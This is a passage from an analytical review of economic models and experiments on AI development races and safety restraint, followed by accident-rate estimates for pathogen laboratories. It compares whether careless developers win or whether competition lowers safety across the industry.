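The most capable team always wins in this equilibrium, even against a careless rival, but it has to give up safety if the rival is close in capability. If teams know only their own capabilities, the more capable ones choose more safety, so the winner is both the safest and the most capable team. With two teams and full enmity, each sets its safety at half its capability, so the teams in the example choose 0.45 and 0.25. If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same level of safety.

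The table gives the average chance of a disaster under full enmity, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

The figures mean little for real companies because the scales for capability and safety are arbitrary. But they show that the risk can be high even when no team is unusually reckless. They also show that skill matters less when more teams compete, because a close rival is more likely.

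Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know the least, though Emery-Xu and colleagues qualify this finding. In their model, teams that learn they are close in capability cut safety sharply, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less. They find that making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless the race is highly decisive. They mention Albert Einstein, who later said he would not have helped start the American atomic bomb project had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace.

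Sharing the prize can reduce the pressure too. Bova and colleagues add a clause under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half, and companies consider those donations 40% as bad as a disaster. The clause reduces the effective enmity to 0.625. In the two-team example with public capabilities, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64, and the chance of a disaster falls from 60% to 36%.

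### Why the most reckless player can set everyone's risk

Polborn reaches a stronger conclusion about the least cautious developer, using a model in which the loosest restrictions any player chooses determine the risk of a catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, the players compete for a prize. A player with looseness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players, so a larger α makes an advantage in looseness count for more. Against a single rival, a player who is 10% looser wins 57% of the time if α is 3 and 95% if α is 30.

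Every player values a catastrophe at −1, losing without a catastrophe at 0, and winning at π, which can differ from player to player. A player with a π of 0.1 would accept one more percentage point of catastrophe risk for a ten-point higher chance of winning. The player with the highest π is the most reckless.

The proof starts with a player whose technology is stricter than the loosest one. Because the risk depends only on the loosest technology, this player can loosen its own to that level without raising the risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. Every player stricter than the loosest will therefore loosen its restrictions, so the players can settle only at a level they all share.

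Once all players share a level of caution, nobody wants to be more careful alone, because that would reduce their chance of winning without making the world safer. A player might still be tempted to be less careful than the rest. This would raise the risk of catastrophe and that player's chance of winning by amounts that don't depend on which player does it, but the most reckless player would benefit most because it values winning most. If that player isn't tempted, no other player is, so its preferences alone determine which shared levels can last.

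Several levels may be able to last. One of them is always the complete absence of restrictions, since a player who tightened alone would gain nothing. Polborn concentrates on the safest level that can last, following Hirshleifer's view that players would naturally coordinate on it. If risk rises in proportion to looseness and the most reckless player has a π of 0.1, the chance of catastrophe at that level is:

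| Number of players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 6.7% | 42% |
| Five | 4.5% | 32% |

The figures would not change if all the other players valued winning a hundred times less. Adding players lowers the risk in this model because a developer that loosens its precautions slightly is less likely to beat several rivals than one. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, more teams usually mean more danger. In both models, a single developer would be safer than two.

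Polborn's result depends heavily on the assumption that players' risks overlap completely. If failures at different companies were independent, a strict company that loosened its restrictions would add a new risk, even if it stayed stricter than the loosest company. This would give it a reason to stop before reaching that company's level. The convergence is therefore most plausible for dangers with a common cause, and much less plausible for dangers from one company's weak security.

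The model also assumes that players can loosen restrictions without spending money. If moving ahead required expensive investment, Polborn notes, players who valued the prize much less might not keep up with the leaders. The model also assumes that every player wants the prize at least a little. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, recalled first thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. A player who felt that way would have a π of zero and no reason to keep up. An altruistic AI company might also have a low π, unless it believed that the world would be better off if it won.

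### Does the careless one win, or does everyone become careless?

When developers respond to one another, "everyone becomes careless" is a better description than "the least careful developer wins." In Armstrong and colleagues' model, careful teams cut safety because a rival is close behind, and a more capable team can win without being the least safe. In Polborn's model, the players end up equally lax about safety, and the most reckless one gains no advantage. It can still make the world more dangerous, because the others know it would overtake them if they stopped at a safer level.

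The least careful developer wins mainly when skill counts for little and careful developers keep their standards whatever their rivals do. This makes it hard for a company to decide whether to hold back. Restraint on principle makes it more likely that the fastest developer wins, but abandoning restraint may lead rivals to cut their own safety further.

Some behavioural evidence supports this kind of mutual pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's previous choice into account and were more inclined to develop unsafely when behind. Rendall and colleagues expect something similar from governments, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival.

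Selection by optimism can happen even if no company lowers its standards in response to rivals. If four companies refuse to take a step that a fifth wrongly thinks is safe, the fifth will still take it. Better evidence might stop the fifth company. Evidence would help less in a race, because a company that fully understands the danger may still go ahead for fear that a rival will.

If the first description is right and careless companies get ahead because they move faster, the leader should take fewer precautions than the companies behind it. If the second is right and competition makes every company less careful, standards should fall across the industry, even at companies with a reputation for care. Anthropic has such a reputation and is in front, yet it has dropped its commitment to limit its own risks whatever its rivals do. That fits the second description better, although one company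 is not much evidence.

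## Economic models of one developer's restraint

A developer that slows down makes its own systems less dangerous, but the effect on total risk also depends on whether its rivals slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up to take the place it has given up. Four economic models published since December 2025 disagree about this effect. The most detailed, Gan's model of three competing companies, quantifies the effect of one company's restraint.

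### Why the companies race

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%, and the company chooses a fixed share for capability research for the whole period.

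A company that puts more into capability research finishes sooner, but it reaches each dangerous level of capability with less safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future value of all three. In return, profits that come sooner are worth more, and finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. For any two companies, A and B:

odds that A wins rather than B = e^(κ × A's head start in months)

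Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a head start of one year multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

In the baseline scenario, each company puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company took a month longer, the lower risk would raise its expected future value by about 2.75%. But the delay would also lower that value by 0.25% because its profits would come later, and by 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize would fall. The gain and the loss are equal, so the company has no reason to slow down.

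By protecting all three companies, the same delay would save them a combined 8.25% or so of one company's value. It would cost them only 0.25% together, because the prize that the slower company gives up goes to a rival. Each company therefore counts only a third of the harm its speed does. A common rule that maximized the companies' joint value would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power. The takeoff period would then last 69 months, and the risk would fall to 6%.

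### When one company slows down alone

Gan also works out what happens if one company slows down and the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Total risk | Total risk if all three use the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

If one company almost stops, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% and the total risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. Even a much looser rule, limiting all three to 10%, would do better, lowering the risk to 52%.

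Most of the improvement comes from the restrained company's own systems. Under the hazard formula, the total risk would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals had kept their pace, so their slowdown accounts for only about four of the 18 points. This breakdown depends on the companies' hazards adding up. If the hazards overlapped completely, as they do in Polborn's 2025 model of dangerous technologies, one company's restraint would lower the total only by slowing its rivals.

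Those rivals slow down because they have more to lose. With one company almost out of the race, each of the other two has nearly a 50% chance of winning the prize, up from 33%. Speeding up by a month now improves that chance slightly more than before, but it also puts more expected wealth at risk. The second effect is stronger in the baseline, where the prize is worth three times as much as the rest of a company. If the prize were worth less than the rest of the company, Gan's formulas imply that the rivals would speed up instead.

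Restraint cuts the company's own chance of the prize from 33% to about 1%. A promise by all three to slow down would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it.

### How much depends on the inputs

Gan calls these inputs illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a forecasting group's worked example. Gan assumed that companies would put half of their computing power into capability research, and set κ so that this would be their best choice. If κ were half as large, they would choose 8% and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as large, they would choose 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81%.

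When the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of the baseline's 69. Competition for the prize also explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule, 44% compared with 65% in the baseline. Each share is an average of two calculations, one that removes the prize competition before making each company count all the harm it does, and one that removes it after. The order matters because the two problems make each other worse.

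Gan does not calculate the effect of one company's restraint in the lower-risk case. Under the hazard formula, total risk would fall from 25% to about 18.5% if the company's rivals kept their pace. That reduction is nearly a third of what the common rule achieves, so the broad conclusion would probably still hold.

### Safety requirements and open publication

A rule could instead require every company to do more safety research without limiting its speed. The White House accord doesn't limit speed either, but it is voluntary and covers safety controls and audits, not a set amount of research. In Gan's hypothetical case, all three companies have to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. But they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, because safer systems make speed less risky. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would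 bring the risk down to 4.1%.

The companies' response is probably too strong to be realistic. They devote 25% of their computing power to safety and 75% to capability research, leaving none for customers, only because the model omits customer revenue. In a related calculation, Gan makes safety research more productive, and the companies cancel 26% to 34% of the resulting safety gain by racing faster.

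Open publication has a much larger effect in the model. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each company's research would also advance all three, so each company would take the whole danger into account. The companies would then choose the slow pace set by the common rule without being forced to.

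Real publication would fall well short of this. Gan notes that companies publish late, keep some research private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they release. The model also treats catastrophe as a failure of alignment, so it leaves out the risk that people misuse published findings. It is more useful as evidence about why companies race than as an argument for releasing everything.

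### Rivals who can watch and respond

Since each company in Gan's model keeps to one pace, it cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish a rival that breaks a promise. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, while firms can move at any speed from 0 to 1. The danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and is zero if it isn't ahead. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

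A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a lower rate β. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Which of these can last depends on how the hazard from racing compares with two thresholds:

lower threshold = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper threshold = (1 − g)α

The lower threshold is the extra growth in profits that firms get when both race. If the hazard is below it, racing is profitable even after allowing for disaster, and firms that start out equal cannot sustain restraint in the basic version of the model. Above the upper threshold, firms cannot keep racing forever, because a firm that got ahead would do better to slow down for a while, even if its rival kept racing. Between the thresholds, the same two firms facing the same hazard could settle into either lasting restraint or perpetual racing.

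In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead has just reached the limit of what is safe. If it slows down and its rival does the same after catching up, the firm's value is about 7% higher than if it had raced. If the rival catches up and keeps racing, the firm's value is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced. The firm therefore needs a reason to expect its rival to slow down too.

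Only the leader's restraint directly lowers the danger in this model, and only until the other firm catches up. A leader three months ahead would stay ahead for three months if it paused, or six if it halved its speed, assuming the other firm continued at full speed. Restraint by the firm in second place lowers the danger only if the leader slows down in response.

Hidden capabilities make cooperation harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever a firm is ahead of safety, the paper's formulas imply that, compared with a firm that keeps pacing, one that is caught immediately is about 14% worse off and one that is never caught is about 4% better off. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside companies could shorten the delay in detection. If the danger is high enough, though, firms can sustain restraint however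 long detection takes.

The model's conclusion is optimistic partly because of the assumption that safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the firms do. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing can also remain stable, even if safety knowledge grows almost as fast as the firms can advance.

### Commitments that rivals believe

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also supports the argument that one company's restraint slows its rivals. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In some circumstances, but not all, one firm's credible commitment to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may gain, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

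Making the commitment credible is probably the hardest part. A company that can rewrite its own safety policy has not bound itself as the model requires, and rivals have seen Anthropic drop a commitment of this kind. A public promise may be much less credible than an arrangement the company cannot easily undo.

In the model, restraint also becomes harder as the industry grows. When more firms compete for a fixed pool of resources, each devotes a larger share to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects that achieving AGI would harm it more than help it. A firm suffers from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it competes, so it may as well try to win.

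### When a larger catastrophe does not deter

Tan takes this reasoning further. In that two-player model, the loss from a catastrophe drops out of the choice between going first and coming second when both players are equally likely to align AGI. When the winner takes the whole prize, a player prefers to go first if the prize is worth more than:

cost of deploying / chance of alignment

For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, the prize has to be worth more than:

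(cost of deploying + chance of misalignment × loss from a catastrophe) / chance of alignment

Suppose that deploying costs 1, the chance of alignment is 80%, and each player would lose 10 in a catastrophe. The thresholds are then 1.25 and 3.75. Any prize between them is in what Tan calls the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose. If the prize is worth 2, going first has an expected value of −1.4, compared with −2 for coming second. Raising the loss from 10 to 100 makes the region much larger, because the second threshold rises to 26.25 while the first stays at 1.25.

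This result depends on comparing only these two choices. If neither player deployed, both would get zero, which is better than −1.4 or −2. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the comparison because, in the model, somebody will deploy anyway. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country can preserve the peace by holding back, and it has more reason to hold back if war would be more destructive.

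Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Their players are deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's are already in one. Whether the danger deters a company therefore depends largely on whether it thinks its rivals can still be persuaded to wait.

Changing the rewards can help even in a race. If the player in second place gets a quarter of the prize, the first threshold doubles to 2.5, and if the players share the prize equally, neither gains by going first. Penalizing only the player who deploys would also restore some deterrence. Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be twice the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe to correct the problem fully, and accepts that no company could put up that much money.

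Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's model. A leader that knows its rival is far behind can slow down, but a player that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush to deploy first. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about openness because their firms earn profits continuously and can still respond after one gets ahead, whereas in Tan's model the first deployment ends the game.

### A rival that ignores the danger

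Rivals respond differently across the models because each model gives them different options. Tan treats a rival's advance as fixed, so restraint cannot affect it. Gan's companies adjust to the new odds of winning and slow down somewhat or even speed up. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm make its restraint depend on the other's, so one firm's slowdown can lead to full cooperation or to none. Actual companies can change course and see what their rivals release, but they know less about what those rivals are building, so their situation is closest to the version with hidden capabilities.

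In all four models, every developer takes the loss from a catastrophe into account. None includes a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary, or doesn't care about it, and so has no reason to respond to anyone's caution. This is a serious omission for a claim about the least careful developer.

Judging from Gan's figures, such a developer would put 95% of its computing power into capability research, since speed would bring it only benefits. If the other two companies adopted the very slow pace of the common rule, the total risk under the hazard formula would be about 45%, compared with 6% if all three did. If those two instead raced as they do in the baseline, the total would be about 77%, so their restraint would still greatly reduce the risk.

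In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a careful firm could achieve much less. A rival that ignored the danger would keep racing until it led, and from then on it alone would determine the risk. The careful firm could limit the danger only while it was ahead.

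## Laboratory experiments on racing and weakest-link games

The companies in these economic models calculate their best response to one another. Researchers can pay real people to play a simplified race and see whether they respond similarly. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where a player's risk-taking could hurt only that player. In older experiments on weakest-link games, one player's low effort hurt the whole group.

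### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them at random in pairs. Their main analysis covers 338 people. Each participant played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move of 1 step and an Unsafe move of 1.5 steps. They could see each other's last choice, earnings, risk and position. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

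Unsafe moves also paid better. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, which tied players shared.

The drawback of Unsafe moves was the risk of a setback, which wiped out a player's earnings from the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one:

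chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table gives the average earnings, calculated from the paper's formulas, of a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5.4 |
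| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe pays better whatever the other player does. At 60% or 90%, a player limited to these two strategies should match the other's choice, and both do much better if they settle on Safe. But against someone who always chooses Safe, a more flexible player can play Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win the prize with little risk.

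### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting any data, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit their results. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time both in the group with a maximum risk of 60% and in the group with a maximum risk of 90%, though the researchers had expected safer play at 90%. A person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict Unsafe play either, though they had expected it to.

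The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model. Participants in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that a large enough change in personal risk does matter. But the comparison is weak because they ran this group later and 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk.

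### How players responded to each other

The data did not support the researchers' predictions, so they looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices participants made from the second round on. They used logistic regression, in which a positive coefficient means that Unsafe play is more likely. The p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if none exists.

| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Main model | Main model, adjusted for first-round choice | Preregistered model |
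|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last choice was Unsafe | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the opponent | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The first row applies to players who had just chosen Safe, and the second to cases where both players had just chosen Safe. A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time after the opponent chose Unsafe.

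The preregistered model, which the researchers had planned for testing attitudes to risk, gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. In that model, that 65% would be 57%. The smaller coefficient could mean that part of the apparent response came from lasting differences between pairs, or that the baseline absorbed some of the influence two players had on each other.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker, despite the paper's title. The effect's p-value is just under 0.05 in one version of the main model and above 0.05 in the others. The effect also seems to reverse for players who had just chosen Unsafe, who were slightly more likely to choose it again when further ahead. A simpler model that combines these situations gives a small positive coefficient for being ahead (0.106), which is not statistically significant. The coefficient may be positive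 partly because players who habitually choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so.

An exploratory finding deserves less trust than a successful prediction because researchers can examine many patterns, and a few will look strong by chance. The response to the opponent is still fairly credible because it is strong in the main analysis and people who play repeated prisoner's dilemmas (games in which each player gains by betraying the other) also often copy their partner's last move. The effect of falling behind needs a new experiment designed to test it. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that none of these coefficients isolates a cause, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one.

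The biggest limitation in applying this result to AI is that a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe at one AI company would also hurt its careful rivals and everyone else. Sharing the danger might make people less careful, because their own restraint would protect them less, or more careful, because they would not want to harm others.

### Weakest-link games in large and small groups

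Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a game in which every player depends on the one who does least. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design in detail. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another, and received:

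payment = $0.60 + $0.20 × lowest effort in the group − $0.10 × own effort

If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who chose 7 when another player chose 1 got only $0.10. Any effort level that all players share is a Nash equilibrium, because working harder than the rest wastes the extra effort and working less costs a player more than it saves. Everyone earns the most when all choose 7, so the players' interests don't conflict.

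After each round, players normally learned only the lowest effort in their group. The large groups had 14 to 16 members, and some of them later played other versions of the game.

| Version of the game | What happened |
|---|---|
| Large group | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| Large group, effort made free | 96% reached the highest effort by the fifth round |
| Large group, cost of effort restored | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
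| Pairs with the same partner throughout | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs with a new partner each round | No clear trend |

Players in large groups started with widely varying levels of effort, then moved towards the lowest. Misunderstanding cannot explain this, since nearly everyone chose the highest effort when it was free. Once effort had a cost again, most players dropped to the lowest level within five rounds, even though they had seen that their group could reach the highest. If AI companies behave similarly, their good conduct while safety is cheap is weak evidence of what they will do when it becomes expensive.

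Better information about past behaviour probably would not have helped much. In a few sessions the researchers announced every player's effort instead of only the lowest, and Crawford reports that this seems to have made little difference.

### Why fear grows with the size of the group

A player who fears that someone else will choose 1 has a good reason to choose 1 too. Suppose that 1 and 7 are the only options. A player should choose 7 only if the chance that everyone else does so is at least:

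cost of a unit of effort / benefit of raising the lowest effort by one unit

In this game the ratio is $0.10 / $0.20, or 50%. A player with one partner needs to be 50% sure of that person, but a player with 14 others acting independently needs to be about 95% sure of each one, because 0.95 to the fourteenth power is roughly 50%. The next table gives the confidence a player needs in each of the others.

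| Cost as a share of benefit | Two players | Five players | Fifteen players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 56% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 84% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

High effort costs can keep even two players from coordinating on high effort. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) describes a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt in which two players each chose an effort from 110 to 170. When effort cost a tenth of what it could earn, players coordinated well at 170. When it cost nine-tenths, they chose 110 about half the time.

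The five-player column is probably the most relevant to a handful of frontier developers. If precautions cost a company half of what shared safety is worth to it, the company has to be 84% sure that each of its four rivals will take precautions before it does so itself. This applies only if safety is a weakest-link good, which it is not when companies' failures are independent.

The same researchers' 1991 experiments support this distinction. They paid players according to the group's median (middle) effort, with a penalty for choosing an effort far from it. Groups of nine settled at or near their starting median instead of falling to the lowest effort. A single low choice hardly moves a median, so players had less to fear from one careless member.

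### Replications and communication

Crawford has little doubt that the weakest-link result is repeatable. He cites a similar formal experiment from 1989 and says that informal versions easily reproduce the result.

All these players had to guess what the others would do, whereas companies can talk to each other. *One Step at a Time* (2020), which reports a weakest-link experiment with 256 participants in Beijing, notes that banning communication makes coordination difficult. The large groups might have done better if their members could have discussed the game first.

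In a different game, studied in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), players who could communicate cooperated more and were more confident, though still not certain, that their partner would cooperate. This is encouraging because a player in a prisoner's dilemma can gain by breaking a promise, as can a company in a race, but each player had to trust only one partner.

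### Competition and fear

Carelessness spreads for different reasons in the two designs. In the race, a player who makes an Unsafe move may leave the other behind. In the weakest-link game, nobody gains from another player's low effort, and players reduce their own effort only because they expect it to be wasted.

The two kinds of game also need different remedies. In a weakest-link game, a player who becomes convinced that everyone else will try hard is better off doing the same. In the race with a maximum risk of 10%, a player is better off playing Unsafe even when certain that the opponent will play Safe. Getting that player to choose Safe requires different rewards or a rule that binds both sides.

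AI companies may face a shared danger while competing for a private prize, as the players in Polborn's model do. Neither experiment tests that combination.

Neither experiment included a developer that was reckless by nature. All the players in a game faced the same payments, so differences in care came from their own beliefs and habits. The weakest-link result still fits one version of the claim about the least careful developer. The lowest effort in a large group immediately limited what everyone could earn, and most of the other players then lowered their effort to the minimum of 1. The person who chose 1 first gained no lasting advantage, so the result is more like everyone becoming careless than the least careful player winning.

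### What students and online participants can show

The race participants were 28 years old on average and could earn a bonus of up to £5 for about 20 minutes' work. The Texas students could earn up to about $35 in two hours. No one in either experiment was responsible for a company or for other people's lives. Companies also have months to decide, specialist staff to advise them and the option of signing contracts, so the percentages from these games provide almost no evidence of how often an AI company would cut corners.

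The experiments are better evidence about incentives. They show that ordinary people can end up acting carelessly without being malicious or unusually fond of risk. Whether more sophisticated players would do better probably depends on the game. Many participants in the 90% race seem to have acted against their own interests, and a company that analysed the payoffs might avoid this. But in the large weakest-link groups, choosing 1 was a sensible response to what the others were doing. Crawford suggests that people who learn to expect the collapse are, if anything, more likely to cause it.

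## The record of pathogen laboratories and nuclear plants

Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and nuclear plant operators actually face the problem these experiments imitate. An infected worker from one laboratory could start a pandemic. An accident at one nuclear plant mainly harms the surrounding region, but it can also turn the public and the government against every other plant. Both industries have decades of accident records, which AI developers lack.

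### Adding up the risk of an escape

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, estimated the risk from laboratories that make bird flu viruses able to spread through the air between mammals. They used American accident reports from 2004 to 2010. In four cases a worker caught an infection at a laboratory of biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels, and nobody detected or reported it at the time. An average of 292 registered laboratories operated during those seven years, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years:

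4 / 2,044 = 0.2% per laboratory per year

By the any-failure formula, ten such laboratories working for ten years have an 18% chance of at least one escape. The same two researchers had published a higher estimate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2012, and their HuffPost article *Managing Risks That Endanger Health* restates it. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) gives a later estimate.

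| Estimate | Laboratories | Escapes per laboratory-year | Period | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 42 | 0.3% | 12.8 years | 80% |
| 2014, main | 10 | 0.2% | 10 years | 18% |
| 2014, worst case | 10 | 2.4% | 10 years | 91% |
| 2019 | 14 | 0.25% | 5 years | 16% |

The rates for 2012 and 2019 are calculated from the other figures in their rows. An escape here means only that an infected worker leaves the laboratory. Klotz puts the chance of this starting a pandemic at about 15%, so the 2019 estimate implies a pandemic risk of about 2.4% over five years. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories reported 639 releases of pathogens, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013). Eleven led to infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person.

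The main weakness of the 0.2% figure is that the four infections happened at level 3, while the 2,044 laboratory-years also include levels 2 and 4. Klotz and Sylvester acknowledge this and say the true rate must be higher. Klotz also found a rate five to ten times higher in a smaller, separate set of reports to the National Institutes of Health.

Estimates of this kind use only an average, so they cannot show whether the worst laboratory matters most. If one of the ten laboratories had a 2% chance of an escape each year and the other nine had none, the average would still be 0.2% and the chance of at least one escape in ten years would still be 18%.

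### How much safer a careful laboratory can be

The virologist Ron Fouchier, who runs one of the laboratories in question, thinks the average is misleading for his own. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), points out that none of the reported American infections involved a virus. He therefore takes the starting risk to be below 1 in 70,000 per year for each person with access. His staff handle the virus only inside airtight cabinets, and he assumes that this and other precautions make them at least ten times safer. He then allows for a vaccine that prevents 65% of infections and a drug that prevents 80% of the rest:

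1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 = 1 in 10 million

For a laboratory with ten people, this means less than one infection in a million years. After allowing for quarantine and other measures, Fouchier concludes that an infection would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

His laboratory would then be about 2,000 times safer than the average in Klotz and Sylvester's calculation. If differences that large are common, careless laboratories account for nearly all of the total risk. The dispute over his figures is therefore also about how much the least careful operator matters.

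Fouchier's estimate is probably far too low. He admits that nobody knows the true size of the gain he puts at tenfold. He also multiplies the factors as if the precautions failed independently, but a worker who doesn't notice an exposure will get neither the drug nor the quarantine. His starting figure is too optimistic as well. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) explain in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* that a record without any cases is compatible with a rate of up to three divided by the number of laboratory-years. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is 0.15%, not much below the 0.2% that Fouchier rejects.

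Lipsitch and Inglesby prefer to measure infections per hour worked, because many people with access to a laboratory spend little time there. Workers at one American research institute had three known infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1% per full-time year of roughly 2,000 hours. This is more than 100 times the rate of 4 infections per 70,000 people with access.

Klotz gives a reason to expect smaller differences between laboratories. Human error caused 67% of the incidents in one set of American reports and 79% in another, and he finds that such errors mostly don't depend on the biosafety level. Better equipment helps less if people everywhere drop containers and prick themselves with needles at similar rates.

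The Department of Homeland Security first estimated the chance of a pathogen escaping from its animal disease laboratory in Kansas at about 70% over 50 years, and later lowered the estimate to 0.11%. Klotz and Sylvester use the first figure in their worst case. They quote a National Research Council committee that attributed the drop partly to overly optimistic rates of human error.

Even Fouchier thinks the research is acceptable only if every participating laboratory takes similar precautions. Making one of Klotz and Sylvester's ten laboratories perfectly safe would reduce the ten-year risk only from 18% to 16.5%.

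### Whether a few laboratories cause most accidents

Surveys of accidents usually sort them by cause, pathogen or sector, and rarely by laboratory. Canada requires every licensed laboratory to report exposures. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, count 71 exposures among 1,052 licences. From 2016 to 2023, government public health laboratories averaged 165 exposures a year per 1,000 licences, compared with about 11 in private industry. Some of this gap may reflect differences in care, but the sectors also do different amounts and kinds of work, and some may report more honestly than others.

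Even if a single year's count included the laboratories' names, it would be weak evidence of whether a few poor laboratories cause most of the harm. If every Canadian licence carried the same risk, the 71 exposures would fall by chance on about 69 licences. Those licences, fewer than 7% of the total, would account for every exposure without being any worse than the rest. Only repeated accidents at the same laboratories over many years would be good evidence that a few are responsible for most of the harm.

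There are some signs that escapes recur at the same laboratory. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2026 review, lists six documented escapes of the SARS virus, four of them from one laboratory in China. These four may not be separate lapses, however. Klotz describes two researchers in China who caught SARS from samples that still contained live virus. Their infections are probably among the four, and if so, one mistake explains more than one of them.

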